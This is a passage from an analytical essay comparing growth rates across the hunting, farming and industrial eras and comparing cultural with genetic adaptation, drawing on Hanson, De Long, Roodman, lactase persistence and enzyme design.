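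The formula fails when extra output makes people richer instead of more numerous. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, while output has continued to rise. For a period like this we have to subtract the contribution of extra workers from the growth of output. Between 1950 and 2000, De Long's output grew by 4.6% a year and population by 1.8%. Leaving $b$ at 1/3, technology grew by 4.6 − (2/3 × 1.8), or about 3.4% a year. That is roughly 150 times the farming rate, not 67 times. (Machinery and buildings account for part of modern growth. If they have a 30% share in production and grow as fast as output, the ratio is about 110.)

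The first speed-up, at the start of farming, would be smaller if hunters depended on land more than farmers did. With $b$ at 2/3 for hunters and 1/3 for farmers, technology would have accelerated 125-fold rather than 250-fold. The start of farming looks like the larger of the two speed-ups in output, but the two are about equal in technology.

The formula also fails if the income at which population stops growing changes. If couples start to marry later and births balance deaths only when income is 10% higher, a population with $b = 1/3$ will fall by a quarter even if its technology stays the same. The formula is also unreliable over short periods, because a population recovering from a plague can grow quickly without new technology.

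### How much of the ancient record is assumption

De Long had no direct evidence of world income before 1820. He noticed that between then and the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, with annual growth rising by one percentage point for every extra $1,165 of income per head. He assumed that the same relation held in ancient times and used it to infer income from population growth. If population grew at 0.1% a year in some ancient period, he put income per head about $117 above the level at which population would have stayed constant. His ancient output figures are therefore population estimates multiplied by income estimates that he also derived from population estimates, so they can't provide independent evidence about how population and output were related.

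The population estimates are weak too. Scholars have censuses from ancient China and Rome, but little similar evidence for most other places and times. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas many later writers used, admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, though they said they had seldom simply made numbers up. De Long found that most published estimates are close together, but warned that this agreement does not show they are correct. One scholar's estimate for 5000 BC, however, is eight times everyone else's.

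Hanson's series has only three population estimates for the hunting era, the two early ones and one of 4 million people for 10,000 BC. The doubling time is about 220,000 years between the first two estimates and about 250,000 years between the last two. Population could have soared and crashed many times between these dates without affecting either number, so the similar doubling times don't show that growth was steady.

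The estimated speed-ups are less uncertain than the population data behind them. Suppose the high estimate for 5000 BC is right, and there were 40 million people instead of 5 million. Population would then have doubled about every 1,900 years until 1500. Growth would be about 130 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 130 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. An eightfold error in a starting population therefore changes both speed-ups by a factor of about two. Estimates of how growth changed within the farming era are much more sensitive to such errors.

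### Separate modes or one smooth acceleration

David Roodman, an economist, fitted a model with no separate eras. In Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $y$ is world product, and $s$ and $B$ are constants. His full model adds depreciation and random shocks. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if $B$ is positive. He estimates $B$ at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last.

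An economy could behave like this because ideas, unlike tools or land, are not used up when people share them. In Roodman's example, one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would by itself double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

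If each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The median date at which Roodman's model reaches infinite output is 2047. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a similar curve fitted to world population. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth began to slow less than ten years after they published it.

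De Long's figures give some support to both pictures:

| Period | Growth of world product per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.006% | 11,000 years |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.072% | 970 years |
| AD 1–1500 | 0.077% | 900 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27% | 260 years |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 120 years |
| 1800–1900 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1900–1950 | 2.6% | 26 years |
| 1950–2000 | 4.6% | 15 years |

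From 5000 BC to 1500 the growth rate barely changes, as expected within one of Hanson's modes. On a smooth curve with $B = 0.55$ that ends in 2047, output would grow about ninefold from 5000 BC to AD 1 and elevenfold from then to 1500. In De Long's figures, it grows 36-fold and then threefold. After 1500, however, growth accelerates in every row for five centuries, so Hanson needed either a fourth curve that he couldn't interpret or a very slow transition.

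Roodman tested whether random shocks could explain such departures from a smooth curve. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible histories from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier data each time, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. In all four tests for dates since 1990, it was low relative to the simulations. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model can't fully accommodate an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

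In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, found almost no support for the claim that the economy's growth rate had risen smoothly, in proportion to the economy's size, since the start of farming. Much of the evidence for the claim came from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC went back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeologists' estimates from radiocarbon dates didn't clearly show the pattern. Garfinkel thought a single change in growth around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well.

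In his reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the ancient data were too poor to show acceleration. In Kremer's estimates, for example, population grows by 0.038% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then to 1500. But if the population in AD 1 was one and a half times Kremer's estimate, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears.

Christiano didn't think this favoured separate modes, for several reasons:

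- A model with three exponential curves has more adjustable numbers than a smooth one, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.
- The data since 1500, the only ones that Garfinkel considered reliable, fit three exponentials badly.
- The radiocarbon series each seem to show a sudden change, but at different dates, which is what random variation around a smooth trend would look like.
- People take separate modes seriously mainly because of a traditional story about two revolutions, and that story depends on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejected.

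Christiano saw a reason to expect a sharp change in growth at the start of farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. If the amount they find hardly grows and the amount they make grows steadily, the growth rate of the total will jump when they make more than they find. This gives Hanson's sum of exponentials a physical meaning. Christiano knew of no equally simple explanation for the Industrial Revolution.

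Christiano's point about adjustable numbers also weakens Hanson's comparison of errors, since the hyperbola, which had much larger errors, had far fewer adjustable numbers. But Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size ($B = 1$), which is a narrower claim than his title suggests, because growth also accelerates without limit when $B$ is 0.55. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation that employed Roodman, later called the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems about right for the whole period, but there is hardly any evidence of acceleration between 5000 BC and 1500.

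If growth accelerated smoothly, the farming era had no single growth rate. On the curve with $B = 0.55$, the rate rises 13-fold between 5000 BC and 1500, so the size of the speed-up at the start of industry depends on where one divides the two eras. Even if farming and industry were separate modes of growth, the measured rate would depend on the length of the interval, as it did for beaks and arrowheads. In De Long's figures, world product grew by 0.22% a year between 800 and 900, three times the average for the farming era. The industrial rate is 67 times that average, but 21 times the rate for that century.

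### Brains, people and goods

Hanson's longest series starts with the size of the largest brain, then switches to the number of people, and then to the value of what they produce. He acknowledged that brain growth isn't directly comparable with the other two, but thought it was the relevant process before humans, because a human economy couldn't begin until an animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved.

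The 150-fold speed-up from brains to hunters depends on treating a doubling of brain size as equivalent to a doubling of population. If an animal's abilities increased with the cube of its brain size, they would have doubled every 11 million years, and the speed-up would be 50-fold. If they increased with the square root, the speed-up would be 300-fold. The brain-size series also doesn't lead to hunter-gatherers, because the largest brain today belongs to the sperm whale and weighs more than five times as much as a human brain.

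The switch from population to output is easier to defend, since the two moved together until about 1800. After that they diverged, and the value of output depends on how one compares goods from different centuries. De Long estimated that three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of income since then by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Without the adjustment, the average doubling time between 1800 and 2000 is 34 years instead of 25. Jones shows in *Growth Over the Very Long Run* how such errors accumulate. Measured income per head in the United States rose about tenfold in 125 years, but if the statistics missed one percentage point of growth a year, actual income per head rose more than thirtyfold.

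Measured output also leaves out most of what people make without selling it. A parent who stops cooking and pays a restaurant raises measured output, even if the family eats the same meals. Someone who looks up a fact in a free online encyclopaedia adds nothing to output, though the same person might once have paid for a printed one. The problem is worse for the farming era, because most families ate their own crops, and De Long's figures rely on an assumed value for that food.

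These omissions would have to be enormous to remove the second speed-up. If true output grew at only 2% a year in the industrial era, less than half of Hanson's figure, it would still have grown 29 times as fast as in the farming era.

### What a growth curve hides

Even a perfectly accurate growth curve would not show what determines the rate of growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

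The doubling was that slow only because about six neutrons in every thousand came late, from the further breakdown of the split atoms. Without them, each neutron led to an average of 0.9946 new ones, too few to keep the reaction going, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring that average to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. A small increase in the amount of uranium could have caused this speedup. Fermi could predict it because he understood how the atoms behaved, but nobody could have predicted it by extending the earlier graph.

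Yudkowsky wants theories of growth to start from *microfoundations*, an account of what the parts of a system do and what they gain by investing in improvements. He doesn't claim that economies work like reactors. The record of human growth also doesn't include the case he raised in 2008, a mind that redesigns itself, because people have never used what they gained from farming and science to give themselves larger or faster brains.

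Hanson's own forecasts show how little the curve determines, which is a serious objection to forecasting from it. His sum of four exponentials gives the next era a doubling time of between 0.05 and 4 years, while his preferred version gives one to three weeks. In a later abstract, he gives a doubling time of days and calls the evidence weak.

The objection matters less for comparing past speeds, since the farming era's growth rate is the same whatever caused it. But it matters for deciding which process to credit. Hanson suspects that farmers made progress mainly by finding and sharing better plants and animals, which would mean the innovations were in the genes of crops and livestock. If so, farming's growth rate reflects a mixture of culture and selection, with farmers doing much of the selecting.

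Hanson defends relying on measured trends because causes are too easy to invent. Language, fire, trade, writing, law and many other things could each plausibly explain human success. In *The Growth Groove Game* he asks anyone who proposes a cause to match it to the dates on the growth curve, which rules out some causes but doesn't identify the right one. He rejected writing as the cause of farming in his reply to Yudkowsky, and anyone who credits writing with the Industrial Revolution has to explain why it had so little effect over the preceding five thousand years.

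He also checked his models against the past. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold. Both the 35-fold prediction and the 37-fold outcome include De Long's allowance for new goods, a multiplier that De Long picked by judgement. Without it, output grew only 19-fold in the twentieth century, so a prediction of 35-fold can be nearly perfect or almost twice too high depending on that multiplier.

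A second test comes from archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson notes that his model cannot account for the sudden revolution in human behaviour that many scholars had placed about 50,000 years ago. He welcomed evidence that stone-tipped spears were 200,000 years older than researchers had thought, and that people at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan lived in some ways like later villagers. Both findings count against a sudden revolution, but they fit a smooth acceleration as well as they fit Hanson's modes. The stone tools that Paige and Perreault studied are harder for him to explain, because the number of steps in making them grew much faster after 600,000 years ago, in the middle of what he treats as a single era of steady growth.

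### Energy as an alternative unit

In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris avoids using prices by estimating *energy capture*, which is all the energy that people obtain from food, animal feed, fuel, wind, water and raw materials. His estimates for the most developed region of the West are about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in 10,000 BC, 31,000 in the Roman Empire in AD 1, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000.

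Energy capture per person therefore grew by about 0.017% a year between 10,000 BC and 1800, and by 0.9% a year over the next two centuries, about 50 times as fast. That is close to Hanson's 67-fold speed-up, but Morris's figures are per person in a leading region, so they leave out population growth, which makes up most of Hanson's growth in the farming era. They also show almost no growth between Roman times and 1800, while world population grew about fivefold.

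Measuring energy capture has two advantages. Firewood counts the same whether a peasant gathers it or a merchant sells it, and nobody has to decide what a Roman would have paid for a telephone. The ancient figures are still rough, because historians have to guess how much fuel a Roman household burned. Energy capture also misses improvements that save energy. An LED bulb gives as much light as an incandescent bulb for about a seventh of the electricity, so a country that replaces all its bulbs captures less energy for the same light.

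Energy can be measured for both animals and people, but using it as a common scale for culture and natural selection is difficult because a change in energy captured may not match the size of the improvement that caused it. In Yudkowsky's example, wolves that are 20% better at hunting replace the old kind on the same supply of prey. There are then 9% fewer wolves, each wolf captures 10% more energy, and the total energy captured is unchanged.

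## Timing two processes on the same problem

When two processes have solved the same problem, we can compare their speeds by dividing the years one took by the years the other took, without converting the results into energy, money or bits. For example, early European farmers kept animals whose milk contained lactose, a sugar most adults could not digest. The farmers learned to make cheese, which contains much less lactose. Long afterwards, natural selection spread a gene variant that let many of their descendants drink milk.

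### Problem, standard and clock

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a problem that both processes have faced.
2. Fix a standard of success, such as "most adults can live partly on dairy food without falling ill".
3. Start the clock when people first meet the problem, and note when each process reaches the standard.
4. Record what each process used up on the way, such as lives, labour or computing.

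The ratio of the two times has no unit. The standard can be in any unit, because it only determines when the clock stops. Similarly, timing two runners over 100 metres doesn't require a general measure of athletic ability.

The ratio applies to only one problem. One process might be ten times as fast as another at solving the problem of digesting milk but slower at solving that of coping with thin mountain air, and averaging the two ratios would require deciding how much each problem counts. The faster process may also use more resources.

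### Digesting milk

Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less of it after weaning, and milk can then give them cramps and diarrhoea. About 35% of people worldwide keep making it as adults, a trait called *lactase persistence*, according to *Adaptation to milking agropastoralism in Chilean goat herders*. Cheese-making is the cultural alternative, because bacteria consume some of the lactose and most of the rest drains away with the whey.

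Milk processing began in south-eastern Europe about 8,000 to 9,000 years ago, according to *Hunting for the LCT-13910\*T Allele*. Pottery sieves with traces of milk fat, found in Poland, suggest that farmers there were making cheese roughly 7,200 years ago. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) report in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the European lactase persistence variant was still very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 72% of people in a German sample from about AD 1200 had lactase persistence, close to the modern share.

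If we start counting 9,000 years ago, cheese took at most 1,800 years and lactase persistence at most about 8,200, which makes culture 4.6 times as fast. Both may have taken less time, because cheese may be older than the sieves and the variant may have become common before AD 1200. The limit for cheese is probably much too high, since milk sours by itself within days and the first herders could have had a fermented food in their first season.

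The German study puts most of the selection between 3000 BC and AD 1200, or about 168 generations of 25 years. That is enough to estimate its strength. One copy of the variant is sufficient for persistence, so if people without it leave a fraction $s$ fewer offspring, then

$$s\,t = \left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

where $t$ is the number of generations and $p$ is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, which rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$. When 72% of people have at least one copy, $p$ is about 0.47. Starting from 0.1% requires $s$ to be 4.6%, and starting from 1% requires 3.2%. Published estimates range from about 1% to more than 10%.

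By Haldane's method, the selective deaths total ln($p_1/p_0$) times the population, which is 6.2 times for the lower starting frequency and 3.9 times for the higher one. Cheese-making instead required labour and pots, and it lost some food energy because it removes lactose, which supplies about 30% of the energy in whole milk.

The two solutions may not have addressed the same problem. *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* (Gerbault, Moret and colleagues, 2009) describes two explanations for the variant's success. Digesting lactose may have improved the diet of herders, or helped people absorb calcium in northern regions with too little sunlight for their skin to make enough vitamin D. More recent work suggests that drinking milk was mainly dangerous during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea could kill. On that account, cheese made milk useful in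 ordinary years, while the variant helped people survive these crises.

The two processes were also linked. Itan and colleagues think the variant would have been useless without a supply of fresh milk, so dairying allowed selection to favor it. Cheese may also have weakened that selection by giving people without the variant a safe way to use milk.

### Cold and thin air

Over the last 60,000 years, people have spread across more of the Earth than any other land species (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011, *The cultural niche*). They were using eyed needles in Siberia at least 40,000 years ago and hunting north of the Arctic Circle by about 32,000 years ago. Some genetic changes probably helped. Greenlandic Inuit, for instance, often carry variants that affect body fat and how the body handles a fatty diet, and northern peoples in general tend to carry a particular variant of a gene for sensing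 cold.

If the standard is surviving an Arctic winter, though, only culture has met it, since nobody can survive one without clothing, shelter and fire. In the late 1840s all 129 men of John Franklin's British expedition died of cold, hunger and disease in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit families lived. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and survived. His two winters measure how fast people can copy a solution that the Inuit and their ancestors had taken thousands of years to develop.

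Thin air gives the opposite result. At 4,000 metres, each breath contains about 60% as much oxygen as at sea level. Newcomers' bodies respond by making more red blood cells, which can thicken the blood dangerously. Most Tibetans carry a variant of a gene called *EPAS1* that limits this response. The variant may have begun to spread about 9,000 years ago, although estimates differ widely. Clothing and fire don't help with a lack of oxygen, and climbers began to carry bottled oxygen only in the twentieth century, so natural selection was thousands of years ahead on this problem.

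But the Tibetan variant closely matches DNA from the Denisovans, an extinct human group. Tibetans' ancestors apparently acquired it by interbreeding, so selection only had to spread an existing variant, much as Amundsen only had to copy the Inuit.

### Tradition and environment in 172 societies

*Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies* (Mathew and Perreault, 2015) compares culture with individual problem-solving, rather than with genes, using records of Native American tribes in western North America at the time of European contact. Tribes in similar environments should behave alike if people mostly work out for themselves how to live in a place, while tribes with a shared history should behave alike if people mostly learn from earlier generations.

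Mathew and Perreault examined 457 practices, each either present or absent in a tribe. For each practice, they fitted a regression with measures of environment, language ancestry and location, then added up the sizes of the coefficients. Ancestry and location together, which they treated as cultural history, outweighed environment for about 70% of the practices. Perreault said in the ASU News article *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior* that this cultural inertia may have lasted up to 15,000 years.

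Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, objected that the totals unfairly favoured cultural history. By their count, 11 of the 17 measures concerned history and six concerned the environment, so history's total would be about 1.8 times as large even if every measure were noise. They also found that 24 of the 457 regressions did not reach a stable answer. For the practice of adding salt to food, the totals were in the quadrillions.

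In their reply, *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour*, Mathew and Perreault argued that their method of choosing the best regression tends to drop useless measures. This is only a partial defence, because the criterion they used typically keeps about one useless measure in six, so the larger group of measures still has an advantage. Their better answer was that the result didn't change when they repeated the analysis with a correction for noise, or when they separately left out the 29 practices that had extreme coefficients.

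The study has no dates for when each tribe met a new environment or adopted a practice, so it doesn't time anything. A basket-making method that lasted for millennia may have been an early success, or a mediocre method that nobody improved. Mathew and Perreault also point out that when a tribe's culture adapts quickly to its surroundings, their analysis attributes the resulting practices to the environment. The practices it attributes to history are therefore mostly the slow-changing ones.

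### The claim that culture now outpaces genes

Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argue that culture adapts humans faster than genes do and is gradually replacing them as the main human system of inheritance. A preprint by Waring and Wood, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, explains the difference in speed with the *breeder's equation*, which animal breeders use to predict the effect of selection:

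$$\text{change per year} = \frac{h^2 S}{G}$$

Here $S$ is how much the chosen parents differ from the average, $h^2$ is the share of the variation that is inherited, and $G$ is the generation time in years. If $h^2$ is 0.4 and $S$ is half a standard deviation, the trait changes by 0.008 standard deviations a year in a population with a 25-year generation time, and by 0.2 in one with a one-year generation time.

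Waring and Wood think culture can have the advantage in all three quantities. Teachers correct mistakes, which raises $h^2$. Learners can choose the most successful people to imitate, which raises $S$, although learning from many people lowers it. And $G$, the time between learning something and passing it on, can be as short as a few seconds.

A few seconds is realistic for gossip but not for most useful skills. A farmer who copies a neighbour's new barley learns only at harvest whether it was a good choice. If farmers passed the barley on before then, it would spread faster, but selection wouldn't have had time to favour the better kind.

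The preprint also contrasts a cultural mutation rate of 11% with a genetic rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁹. The genetic rate is per letter of DNA per year, while the cultural rate seems to be per copied item. Measured per copy, the human genome mutates more often, since each child carries dozens of new mutations and nearly every copy therefore contains a change.

Some of the evidence in the 2021 review supports its conclusion only weakly. The review cites the study of 172 societies as evidence that culture is faster, although that study left out genetic evolution. It also cites the work on songs, novels and cars by Lambert and colleagues, who found rates of change similar to those of short-lived animals. Perreault's comparison of artefacts with animals is better support. The review's best evidence against its conclusion is that stone tools stayed much the same for nearly two million years, probably because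 early humans lacked the genetic capacity for more complex culture.

Waring and Wood also cite cases in which people solved a problem before selection could. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, and lactase pills let people digest milk. However, culture created or worsened nine of the ten problems listed in the preprint. Wisdom teeth, for example, become trapped because better dental care preserves the other teeth. These cases show only that culture reacts quickly to its own side effects.

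In 2025 Waring and Wood published their theory in *BioScience*. University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* quotes Waring as saying that culture solves problems much more rapidly than genetic evolution. They believe the theory is testable, and Nautilus reports that they propose a way to measure how quickly the shift is happening. One index in the preprint is

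$$T_P = \frac{\eta_C^2}{\eta_C^2 + \eta_G^2}$$

where $\eta_C^2$ and $\eta_G^2$ are the shares of the variation between people that culture and genes explain. If culture explains 30% of the variation in a trait and genes explain 60%, $T_P$ is one third.

This index can fall when culture solves a problem. If only some short-sighted people have glasses, access to glasses explains part of the variation in how well people see. Once everyone who needs glasses has them, it explains none of the variation. Waring and Wood accept that genes still play an overwhelmingly large part in human traits. A rise in $T_P$ wouldn't show which process had solved a particular problem first, so dated cases like milk and thin air are the better test.

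### Evolution against engineering

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied the same kind of comparison to a much harder problem. They examined the argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved before people did.

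To measure evolution's resources, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system in its history. They assumed that 10²⁵ nerve cells were alive at any time, most of them in insects, and that a billion years of evolution would be simulated in one year. Depending on the detail of the simulation, their inputs imply between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second (the paper prints 10³¹ for the lower figure). The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, another century would have increased computing power about 10¹⁵-fold, which would still not be enough.

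Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all that work. Much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other features unrelated to intelligence, and the same lethal mutations kept arising. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation by many factors of ten, perhaps 5, 10 or 25, but had no basis for choosing among these figures. Reducing 10³⁴ by 25 factors of ten leaves 10⁹, which an ordinary laptop could handle, but reducing it by 5 leaves 10²⁹, far beyond any existing computer.

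In 2012 engineers had not solved the problem, so their time could not be compared with evolution's. They have since built systems that match or beat people at many intellectual tasks, using a tiny fraction of the computing in these estimates. But they trained those systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so they started with the products of both evolution and culture.

### One chemical reaction, two methods

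Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can choose the problem and measure the result. One example is the *Kemp elimination*, a simple reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. Researchers have sought enzymes for it by computational design, which means calculating a protein that should work, and by directed evolution, which means mutating a protein, testing the variants and repeating with the best.

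The first computer-designed enzymes for the reaction appeared in 2008 and were slow. In 2013 Donald Hilvert's group in Zurich reported an enzyme called HG3.17, made by putting a later design through 17 rounds of directed evolution. In 2025 Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had designed fast enzymes entirely by computer, without rounds of mutation and screening.

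| Enzyme | Efficiency (per molar per second) | Maximum reactions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Early computer designs | a few hundred at most | under 1 |
| HG3.17, after directed evolution | 230,000 | 700 |
| Listov and colleagues' first best design | 12,700 | 2.8 |
| The same design with one part of the active site redesigned | over 100,000 | 30 |

Efficiency measures how fast an enzyme works when the starting chemical is scarce, and the last column shows how fast it works when the chemical is plentiful. Counting from 2008, directed evolution took five years to reach an efficiency of 100,000, and computational design took 17. If the standard is instead 500 reactions per second, these designs have not reached it. But a chemist who wants a new enzyme now can use the computational method already developed, and may need to make only dozens of proteins instead of screening many variants in every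 round.

Neither method started from scratch. HG3.17 began as a computer design, and Listov and colleagues built theirs from fragments of natural proteins. Both relied on stable protein folds that had already evolved in nature, and neither group's time includes that evolution.

### Which problems get timed

Researchers usually choose problems that at least one process has already solved, which makes the successful process look faster than it is. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from Hanson. Several people each have an hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Whether a single lock takes 100 hours or a million hours to open on average, the successful people will have opened it in about half an hour, because the sample excludes anyone who needed more than an hour.

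Intelligence is an extreme case of this, because anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve must live somewhere it did, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows both learn and use tools, although their ancestors separated from ours at very different times, the octopuses' at least 560 million years ago. The same check works for adult milk digestion, because lactase persistence evolved independently at least five times in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

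It would be fairer to list problems before finding out which process had solved them, then record the failures as "not yet solved". Malaria would probably be on the list. The sickle-cell variant has protected some Africans for thousands of years. Europeans learned of a treatment made from Peruvian bark only in the seventeenth century, and the first vaccine came into wide use in the 2020s.

The malaria example also shows why finishing times aren't enough to compare two processes. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against severe malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. People can also forget cultural solutions. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their elders, the Inuit of north-west Greenland could no longer make kayaks or bows. Visitors from Baffin Island taught them how again about 40 years later.

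For many problems, only one of the two processes has produced a solution. Engineers have built radio telescopes, but no animal has evolved one. Grass grows from a seed, repairs itself and makes copies of itself from soil, air and sunlight, and no engineer has built a machine that does all this. In such cases we can say which process solved the problem first, but we can't calculate the ratio of their times until the other process solves it too.

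## Whether speeds can be compared across a transition

One argument holds that a ratio between the speeds of natural selection and culture means nothing even where both have solved the same problem, because they optimize different things:

1. A ratio of speeds needs one quantity that both processes produce.
2. If that quantity is to measure optimization, it needs an ordering, which settles which outcomes are better, and a baseline, which settles what would have happened anyway.
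3. A transition changes both the ordering and the baseline.
4. The two speeds are therefore in different quantities, and asking how many times faster one is makes no more sense than asking how many kilograms make a mile.

Yudkowsky came close to this argument in a 2008 post that he and Hanson reprinted. "What is this 'capability growth rate' of which you speak, Robin?" he asked, and recalled a dispute about the Cambrian period. Some biologists saw it as a burst of creativity and wondered why evolution had slowed down since. Others replied that the main animal groups differed little at the time, and that their separation looks important only because their descendants later became so different. On that view, the Cambrian seems fast only to people who judge it by an ordering chosen half a billion years later.

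### How well the premises hold

Comparing speeds does not always require measuring results in a single quantity. Comparing how long cheese and lactase persistence took, for example, required no common unit for the results. Some quantities can also be compared without an ordering or a baseline. The ratio of two rates in darwins is meaningful without either, but it compares change rather than improvement. Comparing improvement requires both an ordering and a baseline.

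The claim that a transition changes the ordering is the strongest part of the argument. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that intelligence once helped our ancestors to survive and have more offspring, but cites research that now associates it with economic success and fewer children. For example, suppose a society could have ended up with any of eight contraceptive methods, all equally likely, and settles on the most reliable. This is the best of the eight outcomes by the users' ordering, so it scores 3 bits. It is the worst by reproductive success, and scores zero because all eight outcomes are at least as good.

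The baseline also changes. For genes, it is what mutation and chance would produce without selection, while for culture it is what people would work out on their own if they couldn't learn from one another. That is why the study of stone tools counted only tools that took more than six steps to make.

The best reply is that the ordering doesn't have to come from the process itself. Someone who wants earth moved can compare a river with a bulldozer by the tonnes each shifts, even though the river has no aim. Similarly, we can choose an outcome, such as children surviving the winter, and judge both genes and culture by it.

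*Cultural evolution shaped human's uniquely sensitive disgust avoidance* (2020) uses a simulation to compare genetic and cultural change, measuring both against random drift. Its agents get a tendency to avoid contamination partly from their genes and partly from other agents. When genetic change had to wait for new mutations, culture quickly outpaced it. When the population started with plenty of genetic variation and children did not learn disgust from their parents, the two changed by almost the same amount. The two speeds therefore have a ratio in this simulation, and the conditions it depends on can be stated. However, the researchers wrote the ordering and the baseline into the program, and neither can be obtained from the historical record.

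The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. A ratio of speeds across a transition is meaningful once someone states the ordering and the baseline, but a different choice can give a different ratio, and no fact about genes or culture determines which choice is right.

### A ranking without a ratio

The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. If one day is 20°C and another is 10°C, the ratio is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same days are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The first day is warmer on either scale. One might hope that speeds behave the same way, so that culture could be faster than genes without being any particular number of times faster.

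An example of Hutter's shows that this hope needs a condition. He supposes that a chess program's intelligence $I$ can approach 1, which is perfect play, and then measures it by

$$\frac{1}{1-I}$$

This second scale puts all programs in the same order as the first, but its values grow without limit as play approaches perfection. Suppose that in one year a weaker program improves from 0.50 to 0.70 on the original scale and a stronger one from 0.90 to 0.95. On that scale, the weaker program improves four times as fast. On the new scale, the weaker program goes from 2 to 3.3 and the stronger one from 10 to 20, so the stronger one improves 7.5 times as fast.

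Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess because a program at 0.951 is only slightly better than one at 0.950. But this is a judgement about what matters, and he acknowledges that a tiny lead might be decisive in a winner-take-all contest.

The choice of scale doesn't affect which process is faster when both start at the same level and run for the same time, because whichever ends higher has gained more on any scale that preserves the order. Two processes working on the same problem can meet this condition. A comparison of the hunting and industrial eras can't, because industry started from a far larger economy. The claim that industry grew faster in relative terms therefore depends on counting every doubling as equal. Industry's absolute increase per year was also larger, so the ranking is more reliable than the 67-fold and 250-fold ratios.

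### Which clock

In biology the usual choice is between years and generations. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) takes about 2,500 generations as the time a beneficial mutation needs to displace its rivals, and converts that to 75,000 years for people. Bacteria that divide once an hour would get through the same number of generations in 104 days. (The estimate is crude, as the paper admits. Populations that mix their genes can adapt without any one variant taking over.)

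The unit of time can also affect whether a single process appears to slow down. *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016) describes 130 runs of a simulation in which some agents learned from one another. Useful genes spread more slowly among these agents than in two control groups, as though culture had shielded the genes from selection. But the social learners had also evolved longer generations, so the slowdown may disappear when time is measured in generations.

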